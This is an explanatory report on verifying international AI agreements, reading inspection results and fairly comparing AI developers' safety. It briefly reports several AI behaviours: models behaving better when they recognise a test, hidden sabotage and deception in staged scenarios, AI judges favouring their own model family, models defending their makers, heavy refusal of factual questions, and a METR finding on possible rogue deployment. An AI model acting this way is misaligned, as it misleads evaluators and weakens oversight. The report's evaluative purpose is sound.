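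Chemical inspections are a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because many ordinary factories use chemicals that could also go into weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors can also set their instruments to report only chemicals on an agreed list, which keeps the factory's other products secret. Members may demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years, and a right to inspect is weak evidence of compliance if members are unwilling to use it.

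AI differs from both because the dangerous item can be software. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can confirm that a state destroyed a missile, but they can't easily confirm that it deleted every copy of a model. The hardware's purpose is also harder to judge by looking at it, because the same chips can run a hospital's chatbot, train a new model or plan a military operation. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to limit the military uses of such technology without losing the civilian ones. Interwar aircraft factories are therefore probably a better precedent for data centres than battleships are.

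A third difference is that a limit on chips becomes less effective over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is today, whereas better algorithms let developers train a stronger model with the same number of chips. But training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, and very few companies can make them, so most proposals for verification start with the chips.

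### What each mechanism can show

Two studies cover most of the options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could locate chips, rule out a large training run on known chips, and confirm that a test result belongs to the right model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, distinguishes between checking declared uses of computing power and finding undeclared ones. The table draws on both.

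| Mechanism | Can confirm | Exposes | Misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | How many declared chips exist, and where | The state's computing capacity | Undeclared chips, and what any chip is doing | Possible now |
| Satellite and energy data | Large sites and their approximate power use | Little that outsiders couldn't already see | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Available now as a supplement |
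| On-site inspection | Equipment and connections match the declaration | Layout, equipment and site security | Other sites, and software that inspectors can't examine | Possible now |
| Devices on chips or networks | Location, or whether activity matches declared work | Depends on the design; in the worst case, code and data | Chips without the devices | Some parts exist; strong versions need research |
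| Re-running samples of work | Declared work produces the declared result | Code, data and models, to the neutral facility | Work missing from the records | Needs research and a trusted facility |
| Secure computation | The result of an agreed test on a particular model | Only the result, if the hardware is secure | Other models, and flaws in the test | Basic versions exist; not secure enough against states |
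| Interviews and whistleblowing | What staff know, including about secret projects | Staff identities and possibly unrelated secrets | Projects with few and loyal staff | Possible now; effectiveness unclear |

Inspectors can account for chips much as they account for nuclear material. If a state has received 500,000 chips and scrapped 20,000, it should be able to show inspectors 480,000. If it can show only 460,000, the missing 20,000 would be enough for a large project. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The count is less reliable for chips sold before it began, because inspectors have to start from the state's own declaration.

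A state can check a rival's declaration against satellite and energy data without needing permission. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a site with 60,000 declared chips should use about 90 megawatts. If it uses 150 megawatts, it may have undeclared chips, or the extra power may be going to a neighbouring facility such as a steelworks. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because they are less robust than the main mechanisms.

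On-site inspectors can also check limits on what the equipment can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. A thousand-word answer to a user is a few kilobytes, but a complete training update for a model with 100 billion parameters can be 200 gigabytes. A group could therefore answer questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could confirm these connection limits from the equipment without seeing any code.

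Devices could reduce the need for visits. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. Other devices would intercept the data that chips exchange, or measure their power use, and compare this with the declared work.

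Both sides would have to trust such a device. In *Part III* of a series on these devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification. The device would lock itself if the two processors gave different outputs, so neither bloc could use a secret weakness in its own processor. They also suggest testing a random sample of one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the probability of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. (Their footnote calls this the probability that none is sampled, which is 37%.) With ten compromised devices, the probability is only 1%. Sampling can therefore protect against large-scale rule-breaking much better than against the theft of a single model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

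**Re-running declared work** lets inspectors check a data centre's records. They pick records at random and repeat the work in a facility that both sides trust. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 includes at least one false record 95% of the time. The inspectors then add up the chip-hours they can't account for. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verify 7 million of these and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours would allow about 3 × 10^23 operations.

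How much unverified computing is too much depends on the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on new training runs above 10^24 operations, with approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. One data centre couldn't carry out a banned run in its unverified hours, but four like it working together could. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unverified hours across all sites instead of clearing each site separately.

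**Secure computation** is the closest equivalent to the missile sensor. One state supplies a model, the other supplies a test, and protected hardware runs only code that both have approved. The second state learns only the result and never receives the model. Nvidia already sells chips with a basic version of this protection, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined government. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the tested model is the one in use. The test itself can also be flawed, for instance if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual.

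**Staff** are the only source in the table that can reveal an undeclared project without anyone first finding the site. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 200 people involved and 18% with 20. But people in the same organisation face the same threats and share loyalties, so their decisions aren't independent. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

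Baker and colleagues combine these mechanisms into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They think a complete version of each layer could verify an agreement by itself, so if one failed, five would remain. But they expect that states could get around the first three until researchers solve a list of open problems. The last three need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one proposed chip-monitoring device could be ready to add to existing hardware after less than two years of design and testing.

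Physical access can often replace missing technology, which makes Scher and Thiergart hopeful about an early agreement. But relying on access makes Coe and Vaynman's dilemma worse, because the options available today expose the most to the other side. Much of the research is on ways to confirm the same facts while exposing less. Rivals who need an agreement next year would have to let in many more inspectors than rivals who can wait for better devices.

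Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power, especially if the device that monitors a chip can also switch it off. They suggest that several parties should have to approve switching off a chip.

### What a clean inspection proves

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state is violating an agreement. An inspection detects 60% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where the state is complying. In 1,000 such cases, inspectors would detect 60 of the 100 violations and miss 40. In the 900 cases without a violation, they would raise 45 false alarms and get 855 clean results.

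Of the 895 clean results, 40 miss a violation, so a clean result lowers the chance of a violation from 10% to about 4.5%. Of the 105 alarms, 60 are real, so an alarm raises the chance to about 57%. A government that accused its rival of cheating immediately after an alarm would therefore be wrong about 43% of the time.

Repeated inspections help if their errors are independent. The probability that three inspections all miss a violation is 0.4³, or 6.4%, and the probability that all three clear an innocent state is 0.95³, or about 86%. Out of 1,000 cases, 6.4 violations and about 772 innocent cases would pass all three, so a state that passes has about a 0.8% chance of being in violation. The last column of the table gives the results for a government that starts out much more suspicious.

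| Inspection results | Chance of a violation, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One clean | 4.5% | 30% |
| Two clean | 1.9% | 15% |
| Three clean | 0.8% | 7% |
| One alarm | 57% | 92% |
| One alarm, then one clean | 36% | 83% |

Two governments can read the same inspection reports and reasonably disagree about whether a state is cheating if they began with different assumptions about how likely cheating was. An assessor who publishes a probability that the state is cheating should also publish the starting assumption.

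More frequent inspections also produce more false alarms. A state that never cheats has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 inspections. An agreement needs a procedure for following up on alarms, preferably with a different method, because a second inspection with the same faulty instrument may repeat the mistake. Likewise, if all three inspections have the same blind spot, three clean results provide no more evidence than one.

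Inspections of declared sites can't detect violations elsewhere. Suppose 100 of 1,000 states are violators, all of them at undeclared sites, and inspectors visit only declared ones. The inspectors find no real violations and raise false alarms at the usual rate of 5%, so 95 of the 100 violators and 855 of the 900 innocent states get a clean result. The chance that a state with a clean result is a violator is 95 in 950, or 10%, the same as before the inspection, and repeated clean results from declared sites wouldn't change it.

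If half the violations are at declared sites and half elsewhere, three clean inspections of declared sites lower the chance of a violation from 10% to about 5.6%, and further inspections there can never lower it below 5.3%. To get below that, the inspecting state would have to use its next inspection to investigate missing chips or unexplained power use, or to conduct interviews. An assessor should report separate figures for declared and undeclared activity, because strong evidence about the first can hide how little anyone knows about the second.

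### Equal duties and unequal burdens

An agreement can give two states the same duties and still treat them differently. Suppose each has to accept ten inspections a year. State A has 20 large data centres, all owned by private companies, and state B has 50 smaller ones, some of them on military bases. Inspectors can visit half of A's sites but only a fifth of B's, so A gets less assurance about B than B gets about A. If the agreement instead covers half of each state's sites, B has to accept 25 inspections, some of them on its bases, and reveals more of its secrets than A does.

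According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections are less risky for a state with a free press and civilian-owned facilities than for a secretive one, because outsiders already know much of what an inspector could find out. But a whistleblower programme with the same rules in both states would reveal more about the open one, because its employees have less to fear from speaking up. The two states could reasonably accept different combinations of methods if both ended up equally sure of each other.

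The same limit can also affect a leader and a follower differently. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. A limit on computing power stops the leader from using its larger supply of chips, but developers in both countries could still improve their algorithms, and the follower could catch up by copying methods the leader has already found. The follower also has a reason to object, because a freeze might make its disadvantage permanent.

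The right to withdraw from an agreement also benefits some states more than others. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The notice is meant to give the remaining members time to respond if a state outside the agreement catches up. Those four months help a state that can build quickly or already has spare chips more than one that has to import them.

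An assessor who compares two states under an agreement should record what each has to do, what it gives up and how sure the other side can be that it complies. A state that accepts fewer inspections isn't necessarily less committed. The test of swapping the states' names still applies, so if a negotiator argues that state B's military sites should be exempt, the same exemption has to be acceptable for state A's.

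### Offers to slow down if rivals do the same

A company may offer to slow down only if its rivals do so on identical and verifiable terms. It may have a legitimate reason for this condition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A single company that paused would probably have even less time, because it also has rivals at home.

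How much verification such a company needs depends on how much it would lose if a rival cheated. Suppose it gains 1 unit if everyone slows down and loses 19 if it slows down while a rival secretly continues. If *q* is the chance that the rival cheats, the expected gain from slowing down is (1 − *q*) − 19*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 5%. In the first inspection example, one clean result is enough because it lowers the chance to 4.5%. But if half the possible violations are at undeclared sites, clean results at the declared sites can never lower it below 5.3%. The company could then refuse in good faith to slow down, even if no inspection had found a violation.

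But a company can also choose conditions that nobody could meet. "Identical terms" might mean the same date, the same limit on computing power or the same percentage cut. A six-month pause would barely affect a company that has just finished training a model but would badly set back one that is about to start. An offer is more credible if the company specifies its terms, what evidence would satisfy it and who would judge that evidence, and more credible still if it already accepts the same checks on itself.

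Embedded evaluators or auditors could check several companies in one country if all of them agree or the law requires it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can send inspectors to a data centre in China, so an offer to slow down that depends on Chinese companies also depends on an agreement between governments. Until one exists, an assessor should record such an offer as a conditional promise and not give it the credit a company would get for actually slowing down. A rival that made no offer but otherwise behaves the same shouldn't get a lower score.

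Some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. A company that demands proof before it slows down should also demand proof of a rival's behaviour before using it as a reason to speed up.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, but by late November 2026 they had announced no way of verifying each other's conduct. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that the two countries would hold a dialogue by November. They also agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

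According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. Exchanging test methods could make later results easier to compare, but it wouldn't show whether either country uses those methods on its own models.

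Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't say what they are, so it is weak evidence of a new commitment. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

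Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Compliance would be extremely hard to verify. An inspector would need access to military command systems, which are among the last things either state would show a rival. Even the records might be inconclusive, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds can leave the same entries as one who considers each carefully.

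Disputes over chips could make verification harder too. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls can simplify monitoring by concentrating computing power in fewer countries. But Bessent says that China is ordering few of the American chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own. If it succeeds, inspectors will need Chinese cooperation to track the Chinese-made chips from the factory.

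The planned US-China AI incident channel has a better chance of producing evidence soon. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that US-China relations can currently support much more than the September summit produced.

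If an AI agent from China broke into an American hospital's systems, the United States could partly test the reporting channel by comparing its own evidence from the hospital with what China reported, and when. A prompt and accurate report would be some evidence that China's domestic reporting works. If no report came, the United States would still have to find out whether China had concealed the incident or never noticed it.

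## Checking the assessor and reporting the result

If the United States judged whether China had reported an AI incident honestly, it would have its own interest in the answer. Most assessors have interests of some kind, and readers usually learn less about these than about the parties being compared. Readers who know an assessor's interests know which errors to look for, though having an interest doesn't make the assessor's result wrong.

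### How an assessor's position can tilt the result

| Position | Sign of a tilt | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A party or its government funds the assessor | Parties linked to the funder do better here than with other assessors | Compare with an assessor who has different funders |
| The assessor needs continued access | Milder wording about parties that grant access | Publish the access agreement; have someone who needs no access review the draft |
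| The assessor comes from one of the states | The same evidence earns more credit when it comes from home | Exchange the names; add a grader from the other state |
| The assessor competes with a party | The tests concentrate on what the assessor's own product does well | Let each competitor choose half of the tests |
| The assessor campaigns on the issue | Some criteria reward agreement with the campaign | Recalculate the scores without those criteria |
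| An AI model does the grading | Its own model family scores higher with it than with other judges | Use judges from several other families; have people grade a sample |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A company that grants access may get milder wording because it is more careful, so a sign is a reason to run the check but doesn't prove bias.

An assessor described as "external" may not be independent either. The reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 index complained that the outsiders who review companies' safety tests are "not truly 'independent'". The institute also campaigns on the issue, and Axios rightly told readers in its news report that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

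### AI judges

Tests now produce far more answers than people can read, so testers often have one AI model grade another's answers. Several recent studies have measured whether the grading models favour models from their own family.

The measurement is harder than it looks. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models judge each other's answers in pairs. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, and no model judged its own answers. The obvious way to look for bias is to compare how a judge scores its own family with how it scores the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 points out of 100, and the Yi judge showed no bias. But Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared what different judges gave the same family:

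| Family | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three judges | Difference | Result of the obvious measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

(The Llama difference is due to rounding.) Qwen and Yi are equally biased. The average difference of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps on many leaderboards. In one top ten that Awuni and colleagues examined, the median gap between neighbours was about 1 point. Using a different mix of judges changed 18.5% of the pairwise results. Swapping the order of the two answers in a pair had a larger effect, and led the judges to pick a different winner 55% of the time.

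Precise criteria don't prevent self-preference bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used programming tasks where a computer can check whether an answer passes. It compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. For GPT-5, the ratio was 20 to 1, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. A judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failed answers and 0.5% of other models' would have the same ratio. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5's ratio was only about 1.5, and the confidence interval included 1, which would mean no bias.

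On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges, while Llama 4 Maverick graded itself more harshly than it graded other models. On the instruction test, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

An assessor can't look up a judge's bias once and apply the same correction everywhere. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama judges didn't. Awuni and colleagues, however, found a small bias in a newer Llama model.

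Hiding the names helps with part of the problem. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Without labels, the models didn't favour their own choices. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whichever model had picked it. In ordinary text, though, a judge may still find its own family's writing familiar after the names are removed. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own family much better, and allowing for this shrank the measured bias by 61%. An assessor should therefore hide the names and choose judges from families that aren't in the comparison.

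Some assessors also use AI models to collect or summarise evidence about companies. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient towards their own makers than towards other companies. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The effect for xAI was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean a model always defended its maker and always condemned everyone else. They used Google's Gemini to select most of the stories, so it would be worth repeating the selection with another company's model.

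The effect also depends on the question. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, in prompts that mentioned an investment in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly more pessimistic about Google. An assessor who has Claude summarise Anthropic's record, or GPT summarise OpenAI's, should also have another company's model summarise the same documents, then compare the two summaries for omissions.

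Models can also refuse in very different ways, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that these differences in style can distort safety scores. It also calls it a conflict of interest when a model family judges safety-filtered versions of itself. Suppose an AI judge reports harmful answers in 10% of company A's tests and 5% of company B's. Human reviewers then read the flagged answers and find that 60% of A's were harmless, compared with 20% of B's. The corrected rates are 10% × 0.4 = 4% for A and 5% × 0.8 = 4% for B. The reviewers also have to read a sample of the answers the judge passed, in case it missed more harmful answers from one company than the other.

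### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company switched off some of its filters for the other's tests. They exchanged results before publishing on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

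Both companies compared the same six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For much of its testing, Anthropic had a version of Claude invent difficult situations and play the users in them, in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was scoring. OpenAI used several smaller sets of tests, including 13 staged situations that gave a model a reason to deceive the people it worked for.

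| Subject | Tester | Main result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models; o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4 | A Claude model did the scoring |
| Flattering users or agreeing too readily | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some trouble | Scores depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts |
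| Hidden sabotage | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often | The test software handicapped OpenAI's models |
| Conflicting instructions | OpenAI | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 | Human testers found the prompts by attacking particular models, mainly OpenAI's |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini | The automatic grader made more mistakes with Claude models |
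| Factual questions without web search | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; OpenAI's models answered more and made more errors | The order depends on how bad a wrong answer is |
| Deception in staged situations | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies | OpenAI had developed most of the situations against its own smaller models |

When a developer tests a rival's models with its own tools, the results can be biased in either direction. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage: GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all conversations. But developers also design tests around weaknesses they have already found in their own models, which can make those models look worse. Anthropic built its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind, and OpenAI aimed its prompts for conflicting instructions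 at its own models.

The errors in OpenAI's grader show why people should read the answers. The grader tended to accept blunt refusals but marked some of the more careful ones as failures. After reading many of the errors, OpenAI concluded that they explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models in one of its two jailbreak tests.

The factual questions show how a competitor's choice of words can matter. OpenAI wrote that Claude's high refusal rate limits its usefulness, which is true for someone who wants an answer. On one of the two tests, though, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. If model A answers 30 of 100 questions and model B answers 90, and each gets half of its answers right, B gives 30 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. Which model is better then depends on whether a right answer does more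 good than a wrong one does harm.

Some results are more convincing because they went against the tester's interest. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, aligned as well as its own models or better, and OpenAI reported that Claude was best at handling conflicting instructions. Both companies also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 less resistant to harmful requests. The evidence that o3 did better than Claude is weaker. o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models in most of Anthropic's tests, but it had no advantage when Anthropic used a second automated tester. OpenAI ran two jailbreak tests. Grader errors explained most of o3's lead in one, and Sonnet 4 with reasoning off was one of the two best models in the other.

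OpenAI and Anthropic also shared some interests. Each knew that the other was about to publish, which may have encouraged both to be polite. Both also benefit if the public believes that the industry can check itself. Neither company claims to have made a precise comparison. The results were already going out of date when they appeared, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.

### Joint government tests and Chinese assessments

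Governments have also tested models together. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 in the first joint exercise of the international network of such institutes. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents. The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so their results are a poor basis for ranking models.

Joint tests are useful to anyone who makes rankings because they can show how much a score depends on who runs the test. If three institutes gave the same model 60, 64 and 68 points, a 5-point gap between two models tested at different institutes would mean very little. But joint tests can't remove a bias that all the testers share. China was not a founding member of the network, and the American and British institutes that tested China's Kimi K3 together belong to allied governments.

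Chinese organisations also test American models. In 2025, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, launched a platform that monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The GPT and Claude families consistently had the lowest risk. In its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI said its report for the first quarter of 2026 showed better safeguards against misuse but little progress on loss of control.

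State-backed testers in China are starting to ask similar questions. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, updated its safety benchmark in February 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the new version covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a Chinese-led assessment, calls AI safety a global public good. Shared topics make it easier to compare results, but two tests of "deception" can still measure different things.

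Concordia AI's result for GPT and Claude is consistent with CAISI's finding that American models were less willing than Chinese ones to answer sensitive biology questions. The agreement is stronger evidence because the testers come from rival countries. Suppose that if American models are safer, an American tester has a 90% chance of reporting so and a Chinese tester has a 60% chance. If they are not safer, the chances of reporting that they are drop to 50% and 5%. A reader who starts out 50% confident that American models are safer should become 64% confident after hearing it from the American tester alone, or 92% confident after hearing it from the Chinese tester alone. If the testers' errors are independent, hearing it from both should make the reader about 96% confident.

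Testers in both countries may use the same public benchmarks and repeat the same mistakes. Their agreement also covers only part of safety, so it doesn't show that OpenAI protects its models from theft better than Alibaba does, or that the United States regulates AI better than China. They agree that Chinese models are behind in capability, but disagree about how far.

### Four estimates of the gap

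Estimates of China's lag behind the United States range from about three to eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from people comparing different things. People in this debate cite figures from CAISI, DeepSeek, the UK AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models in five subjects, partly on non-public tests |
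| DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months | Its own judgement of V4 against the best models |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks only |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | Open models against closed ones, whatever their country |

Epoch's figure is the easiest to misuse, because readers can mistake the gap between open and closed models for the gap between China and the United States. The two overlap, since many leading open models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American. But an American company could narrow the gap between open and closed models by releasing an open one, without any change in China.

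CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of V4's lag are also closer than they first appear. CAISI contrasts its estimate of eight months with the two months that DeepSeek's test results suggest, but DeepSeek concedes a lag of three to six months in its technical report, as Chris McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). This admission is fairly good evidence that V4 is behind, because DeepSeek has a commercial incentive to present its model as a leading one.

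It's harder to say whether an American supporter of export controls would lean towards finding a large gap or a small one. McGuire takes a seven-month American lead as a sign that the controls work, which a large gap would support, but he also wants to tighten them, and a small gap would help him argue for that.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader improves. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times V4's odds of solving a task. A follower that is always 400 points behind would lag by eight months if the leader gained 50 points a month, but by only four months if the leader gained 100.

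None of these figures measures safety. Suppose a model becomes able to help with serious cyberattacks at 700 points. A model with 800 points is then dangerous whether the leader has 900 points or 1,260. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, makes this argument in a June report, which says governments should ask what Chinese systems can do, not only how far behind they are (CNAS, 2026). The lag also doesn't account for safeguards. An open model that is eight months behind could help a criminal more than the leading closed model does, because the criminal can remove its refusals.

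### How to report a comparison

A report should separate what the assessor found from what the assessor couldn't find out. An editor shortening "company A has published no tests for biological risks" can easily turn it into "company A doesn't test for biological risks", which is a different claim. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers an assessment that lists notable gaps in the evidence separately. The assessment's main conclusion is that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment. A headline that left out "plausibly" and "minimal" would overstate that conclusion.

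The report should give each score a range and say where the range comes from. Asking more test questions reduces random error, but it doesn't reveal an undisclosed policy. If a report combines the uncertainty from random error and from missing information into one range, readers can't tell whether more testing or more disclosure would narrow it.

An assessor should rank two parties only if the order survives other reasonable weights and other ways of treating silence. Suppose a comparison has two parts, testing and governance. Company A scores at least 60 on testing and 70 on governance, even if it meets none of its hidden criteria. Company B scores at most 50 and 75, even if it meets all of them. If *w* is the weight on testing, A is certain to be ahead when

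60*w* + 70(1 − *w*) > 50*w* + 75(1 − *w*)

This is true when *w* is above one third, so the report can put A first for readers who give testing more than a third of the weight and leave the order open for everyone else. If the result depends on a weight that few readers would choose, the assessor should say so.

Every party should get the same right of reply, with the same draft, deadline and standard of proof for corrections, and a translation if needed. Parties may correct facts but shouldn't be able to negotiate the conclusion. A large company with a policy team will still find it easier to respond, so the assessor should ask short, specific questions. The report should include unresolved objections and list the parties that didn't answer.

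Publishing an assessment quickly can conflict with the developer's right to reply. CNAS recommends that the US Commerce Department publish national security assessments of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of release. That could warn the public early, but it leaves developers hardly any time to reply. An assessor who works that fast should call the result preliminary and, when comparing Chinese and American models, apply the same 72-hour deadline to both.

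Each piece of evidence also needs the date it was collected and, for a test, the model version. A report published in October may combine a survey from April with tests from July. If one company's evidence is six months older than another's, the assessor should either update the older evidence or compare both companies as they were on the earlier date.

Here is how a short statement could look for two invented developers, Larch, which releases open-weight models, and Tern, which keeps its models closed:

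> **Larch 4 and Tern 7: evidence collected 1–20 October 2026**
>
> Tern's public product resists misuse better than a downloaded copy of Larch 4. It gave harmful answers to 4% of 500 requests (range 2% to 6%), compared with 31% for Larch (27% to 35%). With Tern's filters off, its rate was 27% (23% to 31%), which is too close to Larch's to tell which model refuses better without filters. On testing before release, Tern met four of five criteria, including every one that Larch met or might have met, so it is ahead however the criteria are weighted. Larch is ahead on outside inspection, because anyone can examine its model's parameters. Across all 20 criteria for company safety practices, Larch scores between 45% and 80% and Tern between 65% and 85%. The ranges are this wide because of what the companies haven't disclosed, and they overlap too much to establish which company is better overall.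 The evidence also doesn't show how well Tern protects its model from theft, how either company uses its unreleased models, or which company causes less harm. Neither publishes enough about its incidents and users to compare harm, and Larch can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers. Both companies had ten working days to comment on the same draft. Tern corrected two facts, and Larch didn't reply. Three AI models from other companies graded the answers without seeing the developers' names, and two people checked 100 answers from each test. Neither company paid for this work, but the assessor hopes to get access to Tern's next model.
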